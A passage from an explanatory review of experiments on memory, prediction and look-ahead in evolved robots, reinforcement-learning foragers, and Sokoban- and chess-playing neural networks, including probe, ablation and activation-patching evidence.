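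The researchers first evolved the driving module with real input, then evolved the prediction module. They scored the prediction module only on how well the robot drove "blindfolded", with the module's output as the robot's only input, and not on how accurate the module's predictions were.

Some robots drove blindfolded for hundreds of steps, using values from their prediction modules in place of real sensor readings. One went all the way round the four corridors on almost the same path it took with real input. Yet the values it generated looked quite unlike the real readings, and the researchers never found a prediction module whose values resembled them.

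The robot controlled its turns differently when blindfolded. With real input, the sight of the rod kept one hidden unit active. When the robot lost sight of the rod at the end of a corridor, this unit became less active and the robot turned right for five steps. When the robot was blindfolded, the same unit stayed fully active, and two other units produced the turns, which took four steps. The generated values changed gradually between turns and worked as a step counter.

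Neither module has memory of its own. But when the prediction module's output becomes the next input, the ten values carry information from one step to the next, like the internal variables of a stateful controller. So the robot was reactive while it could see and stateful while blindfolded, with the same weights in both cases.

Ziemke and colleagues themselves question whether this was a simulation of perception. The generated values were too different from real ones to count as a simulation in a narrow sense, though the activity of some hidden units was more similar in the two conditions. The step counter is better evidence for memory than for run-time anticipation. The robot could use it to time its turns because all four corridors had the same length and evolution had adjusted the timing to fit. A person who sees a longer room before closing their eyes will walk further, but in a longer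 corridor the robot would probably turn after the usual number of steps.

A component's name can be misleading about what it does. The researchers built a module to make predictions, but selection for successful driving turned it into a counter. The robot's path was nearly identical in both conditions, so they had to compare the module's output with real sensor readings and trace which units caused the turns to discover this.

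### Frogs and fences

A model of detours in frogs gives prediction a larger role. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2018) describes the model, which Corbacho and Michael Arbib first published in 1995. It is a designed model that learns, not an evolved robot, but it is relevant to the same question. When a frog sees a worm behind a fence 10 cm wide, it goes round the fence without any training. If the fence is 20 cm wide, the frog goes straight to the middle and repeatedly pushes against it. After several trials with the wide fence, it sidesteps round it from the start.

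In the model, headings towards the worm are attractive and headings towards the fence are unattractive. The frog adds the two effects and takes the best heading. Suppose attraction is 10 straight ahead and falls by 1 for each centimetre to the side, down to 0, and the fence subtracts 8 from every heading it blocks.

| Width of fence | Straight ahead | Just past the edge | What the frog does |
|---|---|---|---|
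| 10 cm | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Goes round |
| 20 cm | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | Goes straight into the fence |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the explanation that the worm's attraction reaches beyond the narrow fence but not the wide one. The frog's current view is enough to get it around the narrow fence, so it needs neither memory nor anticipation. With the wide fence, it gets stuck much like the simple agent in the U-shaped obstacle.

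Learning begins when the frog bumps into the wide fence, which triggers a sidestep. After several bumps and sidesteps, it happens to reach the end of the fence, where the worm is suddenly in the open. This unexpected change leads the model to connect sidesteps with changes in its map of headings. It then builds two new components, here in simplified notation:

$$\hat m_{t+1} = P(m_t, u_t, b_t), \qquad u_t = D(m_t, m^*_{t+1}, b_t)$$

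The map of headings is $m$, the sidestep is $u$, and the view of the fence is $b$. Component $P$ predicts the map after a sidestep. Component $D$ chooses a sidestep that should produce the desired map $m^*$, in which the worm is within reach. When a prediction is wrong, the model corrects $P$. When the resulting map differs from $m^*$, the model uses $P$ to calculate how the sidestep should have differed and corrects $D$.

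After training, $D$ chooses the sidestep from the current map, the desired map and the view of the fence. $P$ predicts the sidestep's effect in parallel, once the sidestep command is active, and $D$ does not receive that prediction. If an experimenter removed $P$ at this point, the model frog should still go round the fence, though it could no longer use predictions to improve. Corbacho treats the detour as a case of mentally simulating the results of an action, but it relies on compiled anticipation, since predictions affect the choice of sidestep only through training.

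The behaviour of real frogs is consistent with such a predictive component, but they could also have learned by trial and error that sidestepping in front of a wide fence leads to food. In either case, they retain something from earlier trials, but once they have learned, they may not need to remember anything from the current trial.

### Choosing between less food now and more food later

Domenico Parisi and three other researchers evolved robots that chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Biologists often explain a species' patience by the environment in which it evolved, but they can't observe ancestral environments, and even present ones are hard to observe precisely enough. With robots, the researchers could set the environment themselves. They used five environments to evolve robots that consumed no energy and three to evolve robots that consumed energy over time.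 They then studied the robots' choices in those environments and under laboratory conditions. The results confirmed that delay aversion, the tendency to value rewards less the later they come, is general.

Robots can evolve an aversion to delay even if their score has no discount factor, because a robot that lives for a limited time could use the delay to collect other food. For example, suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a meal of 1 unit that is 5 steps away and a meal of 3 units that is 20 steps away. The better choice depends on how soon it finds the next pair of meals.

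| Time until the next choice | Small meal, units per step | Large meal, units per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| 20 steps of searching | 1/25 = 0.04 | 3/40 = 0.075 |

Robots selected for total food should therefore evolve to choose the small meal where food is plentiful and the large one where it is scarce. An observer testing both populations in the same laboratory might call the first impatient and the second patient, although each had evolved a good rule for its own environment.

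Energy use gives the robot another reason to avoid delay. If it uses 0.1 units per step and has 1 unit left, it can take 10 more steps, which is enough to reach the small meal but not the large one. With 2.5 units left, it could reach either.

None of these choices requires memory if the robot can sense its energy level and the size and distance of both meals. The robot also doesn't need to predict that it will run out of energy, because ancestors that set off for the large meal with too little energy would have left fewer offspring. A result on delay aversion therefore doesn't by itself show that patience needs memory. To test that, an experimenter could evolve robots with and without memory units in a task that shows the larger meal briefly and then hides it.

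### When evolution misses a solution

Evolution, like training, can fail to find a solution that exists. This doesn't affect Walker and Miglino's result, since their robots matched the chicks. But when Miglino and colleagues' networks without memory did worse, the reason could have been either the networks' design or the evolutionary search.

Ziemke and colleagues' results show that an evolutionary search can miss a solution that exists. They got no good results when they evolved the driving and prediction modules together, but the same two modules worked when they evolved them one after the other. The joint search could also have found the weights that worked. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with ten inputs, five hidden units and two outputs in the driving module.

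The scoring can also prevent a solution from evolving. Suppose that one random network in 10,000 can complete a detour and that only complete detours earn points. A starting population of 200 then has only about a 2% chance of including such a network. Otherwise, every network scores zero, and selection cannot favor any of them. Rewarding exploration as well, as Walker and Miglino did, helps because some networks will score better than others long before any of them completes a detour.

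More generations, larger populations and different scoring all make a negative result more convincing, but they can't prove that no solution exists. In a simple case, a researcher can test every possibility instead. When a memoryless robot's sensors detect nothing, its wheel speeds stay the same until the sensors detect something again. With 100 possible speeds for each wheel, there are only 10,000 combinations, and a researcher can simulate them all. If none takes the robot round the barrier from the place where its sensors stop detecting anything, no weights will solve that part of the task.

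A different control would test Miglino and colleagues' explanation directly. Researchers could give networks without memory units an extra input from a clock that starts when the target disappears. The clock's signal changes over time but contains no information about where the target is. If these networks did as well as those with memory units, they would have lacked only a changing signal. If they still did worse in varied layouts, the memory units were probably storing something about the target.

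## Experiments that give trained agents memory or take it away

The robots in the detour studies had small networks whose weights came from selection. Reinforcement learning can train much larger networks. It adjusts the weights after each batch of experience to make actions followed by more reward more likely. Researchers can therefore test memory in larger and less predictable worlds, but an agent without memory may also do badly there for reasons that have little to do with memory.

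### How recurrence works and how researchers remove it

In a common type of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), each unit's new activity $h_t$ is a mixture of its old activity and a value $c_t$ that the network calculates from the latest input:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t$$

The gate $g_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its old activity that the unit replaces at each step. If the gate stays at 0.1, less than 1% of the original activity is left after 50 steps. If it stays at 0.001, about 95% is left. The network sets the gate at every step, so it has to learn what to keep and when to overwrite it.

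To run an ablation, researchers usually train a second agent from scratch with an ordinary feed-forward layer in place of the recurrent one, keeping the task, rewards and amount of experience the same. They repeat the training several times with different random starting weights, because two runs with identical settings can give very different results. Alternatively, they can take a trained agent and reset $h$ to zero at every step, though that agent has had no chance to learn to manage without memory.

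When researchers instead train a second agent without memory, its network is also smaller. The same problem arose with the evolved robots' memory units. A GRU layer with 512 inputs and 512 units has about 1.6 million weights, while a feed-forward layer with as many inputs and units has about 260,000.

### Acting on the past and learning from late rewards

Memory can help an agent both act and learn. When acting, the agent may need information it can no longer see, such as the colour of a light that has gone out. Learning requires connecting an action to a reward that arrives much later, which the training program can do by keeping its own log of observations, actions and rewards. The finished agent doesn't need this log, and may have no memory at all.

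The delayed rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiments separate these two roles and leave the best memoryless policy unchanged. In one task, the agent sees a new random number between 0 and 1 at each of 256 steps and has to say which of eight equal intervals contains it. A correct answer earns 1 point. The agent needs only the current number to answer correctly, even if each point arrives several steps late. But with a delay, the reward that arrives just after an answer depends on an earlier answer, not the latest one, which would explain why longer delays made this task harder to learn.

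In principle, a network with memory could have an advantage in learning here. If it remembers its recent answers, it can predict which points are coming and stop treating them as results of its current answer. These tests showed no such advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that such a network also has to learn to ignore the past, because the past doesn't help it choose an answer. When they delayed the rewards in a pole-balancing task, performance no longer fell steadily with the delay. This may be because an agent balancing the pole well now was probably also doing so a few steps ago, so a late reward is still roughly right.

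The two roles can also depend on each other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, usually evaluates an action partly by surprises, the differences between what happened and what the value function predicted. Later surprises get less weight. With the settings in the foraging experiment described next, a surprise 10 steps after an action has about a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, and a surprise after 20 steps has less than a hundredth. For PPO to connect an action with a reward 50 steps away, the value function must already assign high values to the promising situations in between. If these look just like unpromising ones, the value function needs the agent's memory to distinguish them.

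### Foraging in a world too large to see

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 × 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, about 1% of the total. Cows wander away from fixed starting points, and the agent can eat all the food in a patch, so it has to leave and come back later. Lakes never run dry, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one that falls below. Eating beyond that level earns no extra points, so the agent has no reason to empty a patch as fast as it can.

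Agents with a 512-unit GRU did much better than agents with a feed-forward network, with five training runs for each kind of agent. The feed-forward agents, which had no memory, often got caught in local loops and survived for far fewer steps.

Size could explain part of this gap, since a recurrent network with only 64 units also did worse. But that result is ambiguous, because a smaller network has less capacity for both computation and memory. The loops are better evidence that memory mattered, because an agent that reacts only to its surroundings can circle the same few squares indefinitely, as the simple agent in the U-shaped obstacle did.

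The agents with memory first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then took direct routes back to patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested them in new arenas and kept their weights fixed, so the weights could not contain a map of the food. An agent had to use information from the current run to return deliberately to a patch outside its view.

The researchers also analysed which patch an agent would eat from next, using what had happened at each patch up to 50 steps before the meal. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had met fewer predators, seen more cows and eaten less often. This suggests that they remembered something about individual patches. But a wandering agent would also tend to return to recently visited patches, which are likely to be nearby, and would more easily come across patches with many cows. Running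 the same analysis on the memoryless agents would show how much of the pattern arises without memory.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as implicit planning, although the agents had no separate component for predicting the results of actions. Their main evidence is that a simple decoder could use the network's activity to estimate an agent's past and future positions, relative to its starting point, better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps away.

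This is limited evidence of planning, because an agent's position in 50 steps depends heavily on its current position and heading, and a record of those may be enough to predict it. The decoding also worked only in agents given extra training to report their own position. Agents without this training moved in much the same way, though they did worse in large arenas. A stronger test would be to alter the activity that represents a future position, as researchers have done with planning representations in other networks.

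Standing still is even less reliable as a sign of foresight. Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, which could have looked like patience. They later abandoned this strategy, which the researchers call "fishing", for long trips and did better.

### What planning adds to remembering

The foraging agents learned to remember and to choose routes at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each ability contributed. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares mostly hand-written strategies, none of which could fail merely because training had gone badly.

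Each day, the agent starts from the centre of a 15 × 15 grid and has to reach food in one corner. It can sense only the four adjacent squares. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, and about a tenth of them move overnight. The agent works out its position by counting its moves, but about 2% of them go wrong, which makes it lose track of where it is.

Some agents can sense, as if by smell, which moves bring them closer to the food. Most combine two strategies and switch when one fails or runs out of time. The planning agent, which has no sense of smell, records the barriers and food it has seen over several days, builds a map from them, and searches it for a route.

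| Strategy | What the agent remembers | Average steps to food |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | 1,965 |
| Random moves, avoiding stepping straight back | Its last move | 536 |
| Smell, then random moves without stepping back | Its last move | 200 |
| Least-visited neighbouring square | Today's visits | 250 |
| Smell, then least-visited square | Today's visits | 99 |
| Yesterday's path, then least-visited square | Yesterday's path and today's visits | 209 |
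| Map and planning, then least-visited square | Several days' observations and today's visits | 80 |
| Planning with complete, current information | Not applicable | 15.5 |

Remembering one move cut the random agent's journey by almost three quarters. The planning agent took far fewer steps on average than the agent that combined smell with random moves, but their medians were about equal, at 35 and 37 steps. The gap in averages came mainly from bad days, when the smell-guided agent got stuck behind barriers. Its worst day took about 3,300 steps, compared with about 1,700 for the planning agent.

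The agent that plans from a map needed at most half as many steps on average as the one that repeats yesterday's path. In a grid where nothing changed and no moves went wrong, the path-repeating agent averaged 28 steps without barriers, and the planning agent averaged 14, the shortest possible. With barriers on 10% of the squares, they averaged 44.6 and 14.5. Both agents remembered, but the path-repeating agent was limited to the route it had happened to find, while the planning agent could use run-time anticipation to combine what it saw on different trips into a route it had never walked.

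The planning agent's advantage grew with distance and with the density of barriers. When Madani and colleagues enlarged the grid to as much as 50 × 50 and made every move reliable, the agent with smell and random moves eventually took more than 30 times as many steps as the planning agent. Unreliable moves reduced the planning agent's advantage, especially on large grids, and with enough of them the smell-guided agent did better. Small position errors add up over a long trip, so the planning agent puts the food in the wrong place on its map. In one run with 2% errors, it began its fourth day certain that three squares held food, when only one did.

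An agent's memory also has to go back far enough. When the food alternated between two corners, a planning agent that kept one day's records took 178 steps, slightly worse than the smell-guided agent's average of about 160. With two days' records, it took 28. When the food appeared in one of four corners at random, the planning agent still took 159 steps with five days' records and 129 with ten. Its performance got worse when the researchers stopped updating its records after day 10 while barriers continued to move.

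Madani and colleagues also trained a neural network on the task, using its position and the contents of the adjacent squares as input. In a grid with no barriers or other changes, this information is enough to choose the best move without memory. Yet the network averaged 80 steps a day over the first 20 days and still took about 20 a day after 200 days. With barriers on 10% of the squares, learning became unstable, and some days lasted tens of thousands of steps.

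The network had difficulty connecting moves with a distant reward. It had to discover the value of squares near the food first, then gradually work back to squares farther away. The planning agent could record the food's location after one successful trip and use it the next morning, without the many repetitions the network needed. Other network designs might learn faster, and the comparison counts only steps, not the computation used for planning. The planning agent's advantage would be smaller if it had to stand still while it planned, as in Tileworld.

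### Tests with a temptation in view

None of these foraging tasks offers the agent a small reward that it must leave alone to get a larger one. The pillar test in Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's Articulated Animal AI environment does, since the green food stays within reach while the yellow food descends. Their test bench also includes several kinds of detour:

- A transparent wall covers the food, which remains visible, and other walls stand in the way. Higher difficulty means larger walls and more of them.
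- The agent searches a maze for food hidden behind a wall.
- Food moves behind a wall and out of sight. The agent must go to the side where it disappeared, because there is a hole on the other side.
- The agent must push over a plank to cross a trench. At higher difficulty, it has to choose the plank from among walls.

The positions vary between runs, so an agent cannot succeed by storing one fixed route in its weights. Comparing results from the transparent wall and disappearing food tests can help show what memory contributes. If removing an agent's memory harmed its performance only when the food disappeared, it probably could no longer remember where the food was. If it did equally badly on both tests, the ablation might have damaged something more general, such as its ability to walk round a wall.

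Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz published these tests without scores for any agent. They summarise the results of a competition, launched around 2019, that used the original Animal-AI environment, which has a simple spherical agent. Even the best programs did significantly worse than a human child on preferences, obstacles, spatial reasoning, object permanence and every other category except basic food retrieval, counting food, and finding their way when the lights go out.

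This pattern doesn't point to memory as the main weakness. The programs kept up in three categories, including navigating in the dark, which requires an agent to remember its surroundings. They did worse at getting round a visible obstacle, which may require no memory. The results are also too old to indicate how well current agents would do. Because the entries differed in many ways, the results cannot show what adding memory to a given agent would change.

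### When reward fails to teach an agent what to remember

An agent with a recurrent network won't necessarily learn to store anything useful. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with tasks whose hidden state the experimenter always knows. In the simplest task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent earns a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even.

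An agent that tracks whether the count is odd or even can always win when it chooses the last symbol, and wins half the time when chance chooses it, so its overall success rate is 75%. Guessing wins 50% of the time, or two thirds of the best possible rate. The agent needs only one bit of memory, but unlike the light's colour in the earlier cue example, this bit may change at every step.

A GRU can easily do this. When Allchin trained one directly to output the hidden state, it was always right, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. Agents trained from reward alone with A2C, a simple method, reached only 66% of the best possible success rate, no better than guessing. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts the hidden state from the network's activity, also did no better than chance. Training for five times as long made no difference. With another method, PPO, the agents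 reached about 80%, and the probe did somewhat better than chance.

So the first agents failed even though their networks could have stored the necessary bit. Allchin suggests that the reward gave them too little information about their early choices. A later random symbol makes an odd and an even total equally likely, whatever the agent chose before, so its early choices don't affect its average reward as long as it ignores the count when making later ones. When Allchin added rewards along the way, calculated from the best possible play, the probe could recover much more of the hidden state. The agents never developed the memory they needed while acting because they had failed to connect actions with rewards during learning.

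When trained with A2C, an agent with a recurrent network did no better than chance, so an experimenter who had tried only A2C might have concluded that memory is useless in this task. Comparing agents with and without memory can therefore fail to show that a task requires memory if the training method is too weak.

Allchin then tested PPO on 153 new tasks. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different hidden states to the same one, so the whole history continues to matter, as it does in the odd-or-even task. Agents failed to develop a readable record of the state in 86 of these tasks. A record counted as readable if the probe closed at least half the gap in accuracy between always guessing the most common state and being right every time. In the other 50 tasks, some symbols can erase differences between histories, so recent symbols are often enough to identify the state. Agents failed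 in 20 of those.

Agents rarely earned high rewards without knowing the state. In the 106 tasks where they failed the probe test, their median success was 48% of the best possible, and they reached 85% in only two. They reached 85% in 26 of the tasks where they passed, so high reward was a fairly good sign that an agent was tracking the state, though not proof.

The opposite inference, from a readable state to good performance, was less reliable. In 21 tasks, the probe could read the state but the agent fell short of 85%. In one of Allchin's other tasks, where the sequence has to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always naming the most common state. The agent had the information but did not act on it well enough, reaching only 41% of the best possible success rate.

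What the agent can see also affects how much it has to remember. In a task with five hidden states, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step. When the symbol was always random, the probe did 14 percentage points better than always guessing the most common state. When the symbol revealed the state on a tenth of the steps, this advantage rose to 38 points, even without any extra training to predict the symbol, because the agent only had to keep track of what happened since the last hint. A task that seems to require a long memory may therefore require only a short one if its designer has overlooked such a clue.

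### Stored information that never reaches a decision

In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a robot uses what it has stored. Their system, SimpleARM, adds a memory to a robot controller made of two networks. One uses the current scene to propose the next subgoal, such as picking up a certain block, and the other carries it out. SimpleARM records facts such as which cover hides which block, how many repetitions the robot has completed, and what route a demonstration followed. It consults a record only when the proposed subgoal depends on the past.

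On 16 tasks designed to require memory, the robot succeeded 67% of the time with SimpleARM and 33% of the time with a controller that had no memory. The best competing system, which stored sampled camera images, succeeded 45% of the time. The systems also differ in other ways, so these rates don't show how much of the difference came from memory.

Zhang and colleagues got clearer evidence by removing one kind of record at a time without retraining any of the networks, so differences in training could not explain the results.

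| Record removed | Change in success where the robot consults it | Change where it stores the record but never consults it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | −68.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Number of repetitions | −62.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Objects indicated in a demonstration | −44.7 points | 0.0 points |

The robot's memory contained the records in the last column, but they had almost no effect on what it did. The same could be true of a stored decision to wait. If an agent never consults that decision when a tempting reward appears, finding it in memory would not explain why the agent waits.

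Consulting memory too freely also caused problems. Overall success fell by 11.9 points when the researchers let a language model decide at every subgoal whether to use the stored records. Irrelevant records sometimes replaced subgoals that the robot should have chosen from the current view. Incorrect records were even more harmful. In a task that required a set number of swings, the robot succeeded in 82 of 88 attempts when its count was right, but in none of 17 when the count was too low.

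The best kind of memory also varied between tasks. In a task that required stopping a cube at the right time, SimpleARM never succeeded, while the system with sampled images succeeded 42% of the time. Recent images contain information about movement that SimpleARM's records leave out. In another, which required picking up an object a set number of times, the controller without memory succeeded in 92.7% of attempts and SimpleARM in 91.3%. The designers meant this task to test memory, but the robot could evidently do about as well using only what it saw at the moment and the habits it had learned in training.

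## Evidence of look-ahead inside trained networks

A network may contain information about the future that has no effect on what it does, just as SimpleARM's robot stored records that it never consulted. Researchers who look for anticipation inside a network therefore start by training a probe to predict a future event, such as the agent's move five steps later, from the network's activity. Then they alter that activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

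### What probes and interventions can show

Suppose an agent always turns left at the end of a blue corridor and right at the end of a red one. A probe trained on the network's activity halfway down the corridor could predict the turn perfectly, but it might only be detecting the colour of the walls. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw camera image. If it does equally well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network looks ahead. Another check is to train a probe on a network with random weights, which shows how well a probe can predict the turn without anything the network learned in training.

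Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. The network might calculate the coming turn as a by-product and choose its next step in some other way. To test this, researchers can replace the activity for "left" with the activity for "right" in a blue corridor. If the agent then turns right, that activity affects its behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to almost any activity in a network will disrupt its behaviour. Researchers therefore compare their changes with random ones of similar size and look for a specific new behaviour instead of just a worse score.

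### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left, which often means walking away from the target first.

The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance, so some memoryless policy is optimal, but it is hard to work out what that policy would do. A recurrent network could help by spreading a long calculation over several steps, even though the agent has no hidden facts to remember.

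Guez and colleagues introduced such an agent in 2019, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its three recurrent layers hold grids of activity with the same layout as the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learns by trial and error and has no separate component for predicting the results of actions. Even so, it solves more levels if it has to stand still at the start, which gives it extra time to compute. Two later papers report a gain of 4.7% but differ on the number of extra steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives six, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give ten in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

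In some levels, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six extra steps at the start prevented this mistake. Placing a box is a small success that can block the rest of the level, so holding back is close to delaying gratification. The agent also often pauses on its own before acting, and its plan changes faster during these pauses. It seems to be using the time to compute, though an observer might call this patience.

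In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DRC agent plans. By their definition, a planning agent forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square of an 8 × 8 board, the direction (if any) from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the agent would next push a box off it. The simplest probes received only the 32 activity values at that square, yet did far better than probes that received the raw board.

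Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, these paths became better predictions of its later moves. In some levels, a path first followed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. This suggests that the agent evaluates its plans, though the evidence for this is mainly individual examples.

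The evidence that the plans guide behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and a pattern for the right direction to the start of the long path. With these changes in the third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, which worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

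Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a DRC network builds its plans. Individual channels, each a grid of activity covering the board, represent movement in one direction, so the plans could be read without a probe. If a box channel for "right" is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

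Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. In simplified form, the network first activates "right" at column 1 and at column 4, where a push would move the box onto the target. The activity then spreads to columns 2 and 3, which completes the path. If there were a wall at column 3, the network would produce negative activity there. The weights that extend paths would also spread this negative activity backwards, erasing the last few steps so that another path could develop.

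These weights contain part of a world model, since they encode that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. The researchers could see the agent using this model, whereas Richens and colleagues recovered a model from an agent's choices, which can't show whether the agent uses it. The researchers also improved the agent, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

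Taufeeque and colleagues then tested how much the agent relies on remembering its plan. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent paths. They stopped these channels from carrying anything over from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute their values from the latest board and its other channels. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

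An agent can therefore depend heavily on memory even when it can see everything that matters. A memoryless policy could play just as well in principle, but this network seems unable to compute one from scratch before each move. It remembers a partly finished calculation about the future. It keeps revising its plan, so this memory doesn't amount to commitment. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent changed a box's target after it had started to act.

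### Sacrificing a piece in a single pass

A chess board also shows nearly everything that matters for choosing a move, with exceptions such as how often the same position has already occurred, since a third occurrence can end the game in a draw. Leela Chess Zero is a program of the same kind as AlphaZero. With the search switched off, its network proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network looks ahead during that pass, so it does not rely only on compiled anticipation.

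The original network receives recent positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current board, so it had no memory of the game, and this didn't make it weaker. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a much smaller network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves. Many of the puzzles involve a sacrifice like this. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to.

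The network has separate activity for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a second version with one small change to the pieces, chosen so that the original move was no longer good but the smaller network hardly reacted. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the changed version.

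The researchers measured the effect of patching on the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move. Patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched every square except the destinations of the first and third moves and the square they had altered. The largest effect from any of these squares, taken for each puzzle, averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

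A probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from that square to the destination of the first move. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues don't have a full description of the process, but their results suggest roughly how the network can sacrifice the knight:

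1. In the middle layers, activity at h4 represents the rook's future move. Attention heads that follow the way rooks move help to work out what the rook could do from there.
2. The head in layer 12 passes information from h4 to g6.
3. The last layers use this information to give a high probability to moving the knight to g6.

After Black takes the knight, the network receives the new board and starts again. It has no record of the sacrifice or the reason for it, but it doesn't need one because checkmate is now one move away. Its two moves form a plan because each position has only one winning move. The network's anticipation is partly compiled, because training stored a method of looking ahead, and partly run-time, because the network applies that method while choosing a move.

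Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to require look-ahead and examined only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the fifth move also affected the network's choice in many puzzles, with weaker evidence for the seventh. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives.

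Cruz's results also show why probes alone aren't enough evidence of look-ahead. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network's activity, but when a reply landed on a square not shared with another move in the line, patching the activity at that square had no significant direct effect on the chosen move. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. However, the head in layer 12 responds to similar patterns of moves whether they come earlier or later in a line, which fits a general method better than a collection of memorised answers.

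### Finding a sacrifice and not playing it

A network can also find a winning move by looking ahead and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) developed a way to see which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but did not choose it at the final layer. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move, one without a capture or check. In these puzzles, patching, ablation and probes all gave evidence of look-ahead much like that in the puzzles the network solved.

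Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they altered activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But in a more general collection, the altered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than recover moves the network had already found.

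Sandmann and colleagues suggest that caution is a sensible habit in ordinary games but gives the wrong answer in some rare positions. So an agent that refuses to give something up now may still have represented the later gain correctly. The refusal could come from steep discounting or from a learned habit that overrides the prediction.

### A chess network that doesn't settle on a plan

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on positions from 10 million human chess games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches many moves ahead, supplied estimates of the chance of winning after every legal move. The networks learned to make these estimates without searching, and they play the move with the highest estimate. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

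Yet in overwhelmingly winning positions, these networks sometimes play almost at random and fail to finish the game. In one game, a smaller version moved a knight to d6, which could force checkmate in five moves, when moving it to h6 could have forced checkmate in three. This would have done little harm if the network had kept to the slower plan, but nothing ensured that it would.

The problem comes from how Ruoss and colleagues recorded the chances of winning. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, they recorded 100%, however many moves it would take. They also divided the percentages into 128 equal ranges, so other very strong moves could also fall in the top range. When several moves have nearly the same rating, small errors in the ratings determine which one the network plays. After the opponent's reply, the network rates the moves again with no record of which plan its last move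 served, and may choose one that serves a different plan.

A simple example shows the drawback. A piece starts at 0 on a line, moves one step at a time, and wins when it reaches −3 or 3. It can still win from any position, so every move is rated 100%.

| How the agent chooses | Average moves to win | Chance of winning if each move has a 1% risk of a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rates all moves equally and picks at random | 9 | 92% |
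| Rates all moves equally but repeats its first direction | 3 | 97% |
| Prefers the move that leaves it closer to a win | 3 | 97% |

A fixed tie-breaking rule can be even worse. If the agent moves right at 0 and left at 1, it goes back and forth forever. In chess, such repetition would lead to a draw.

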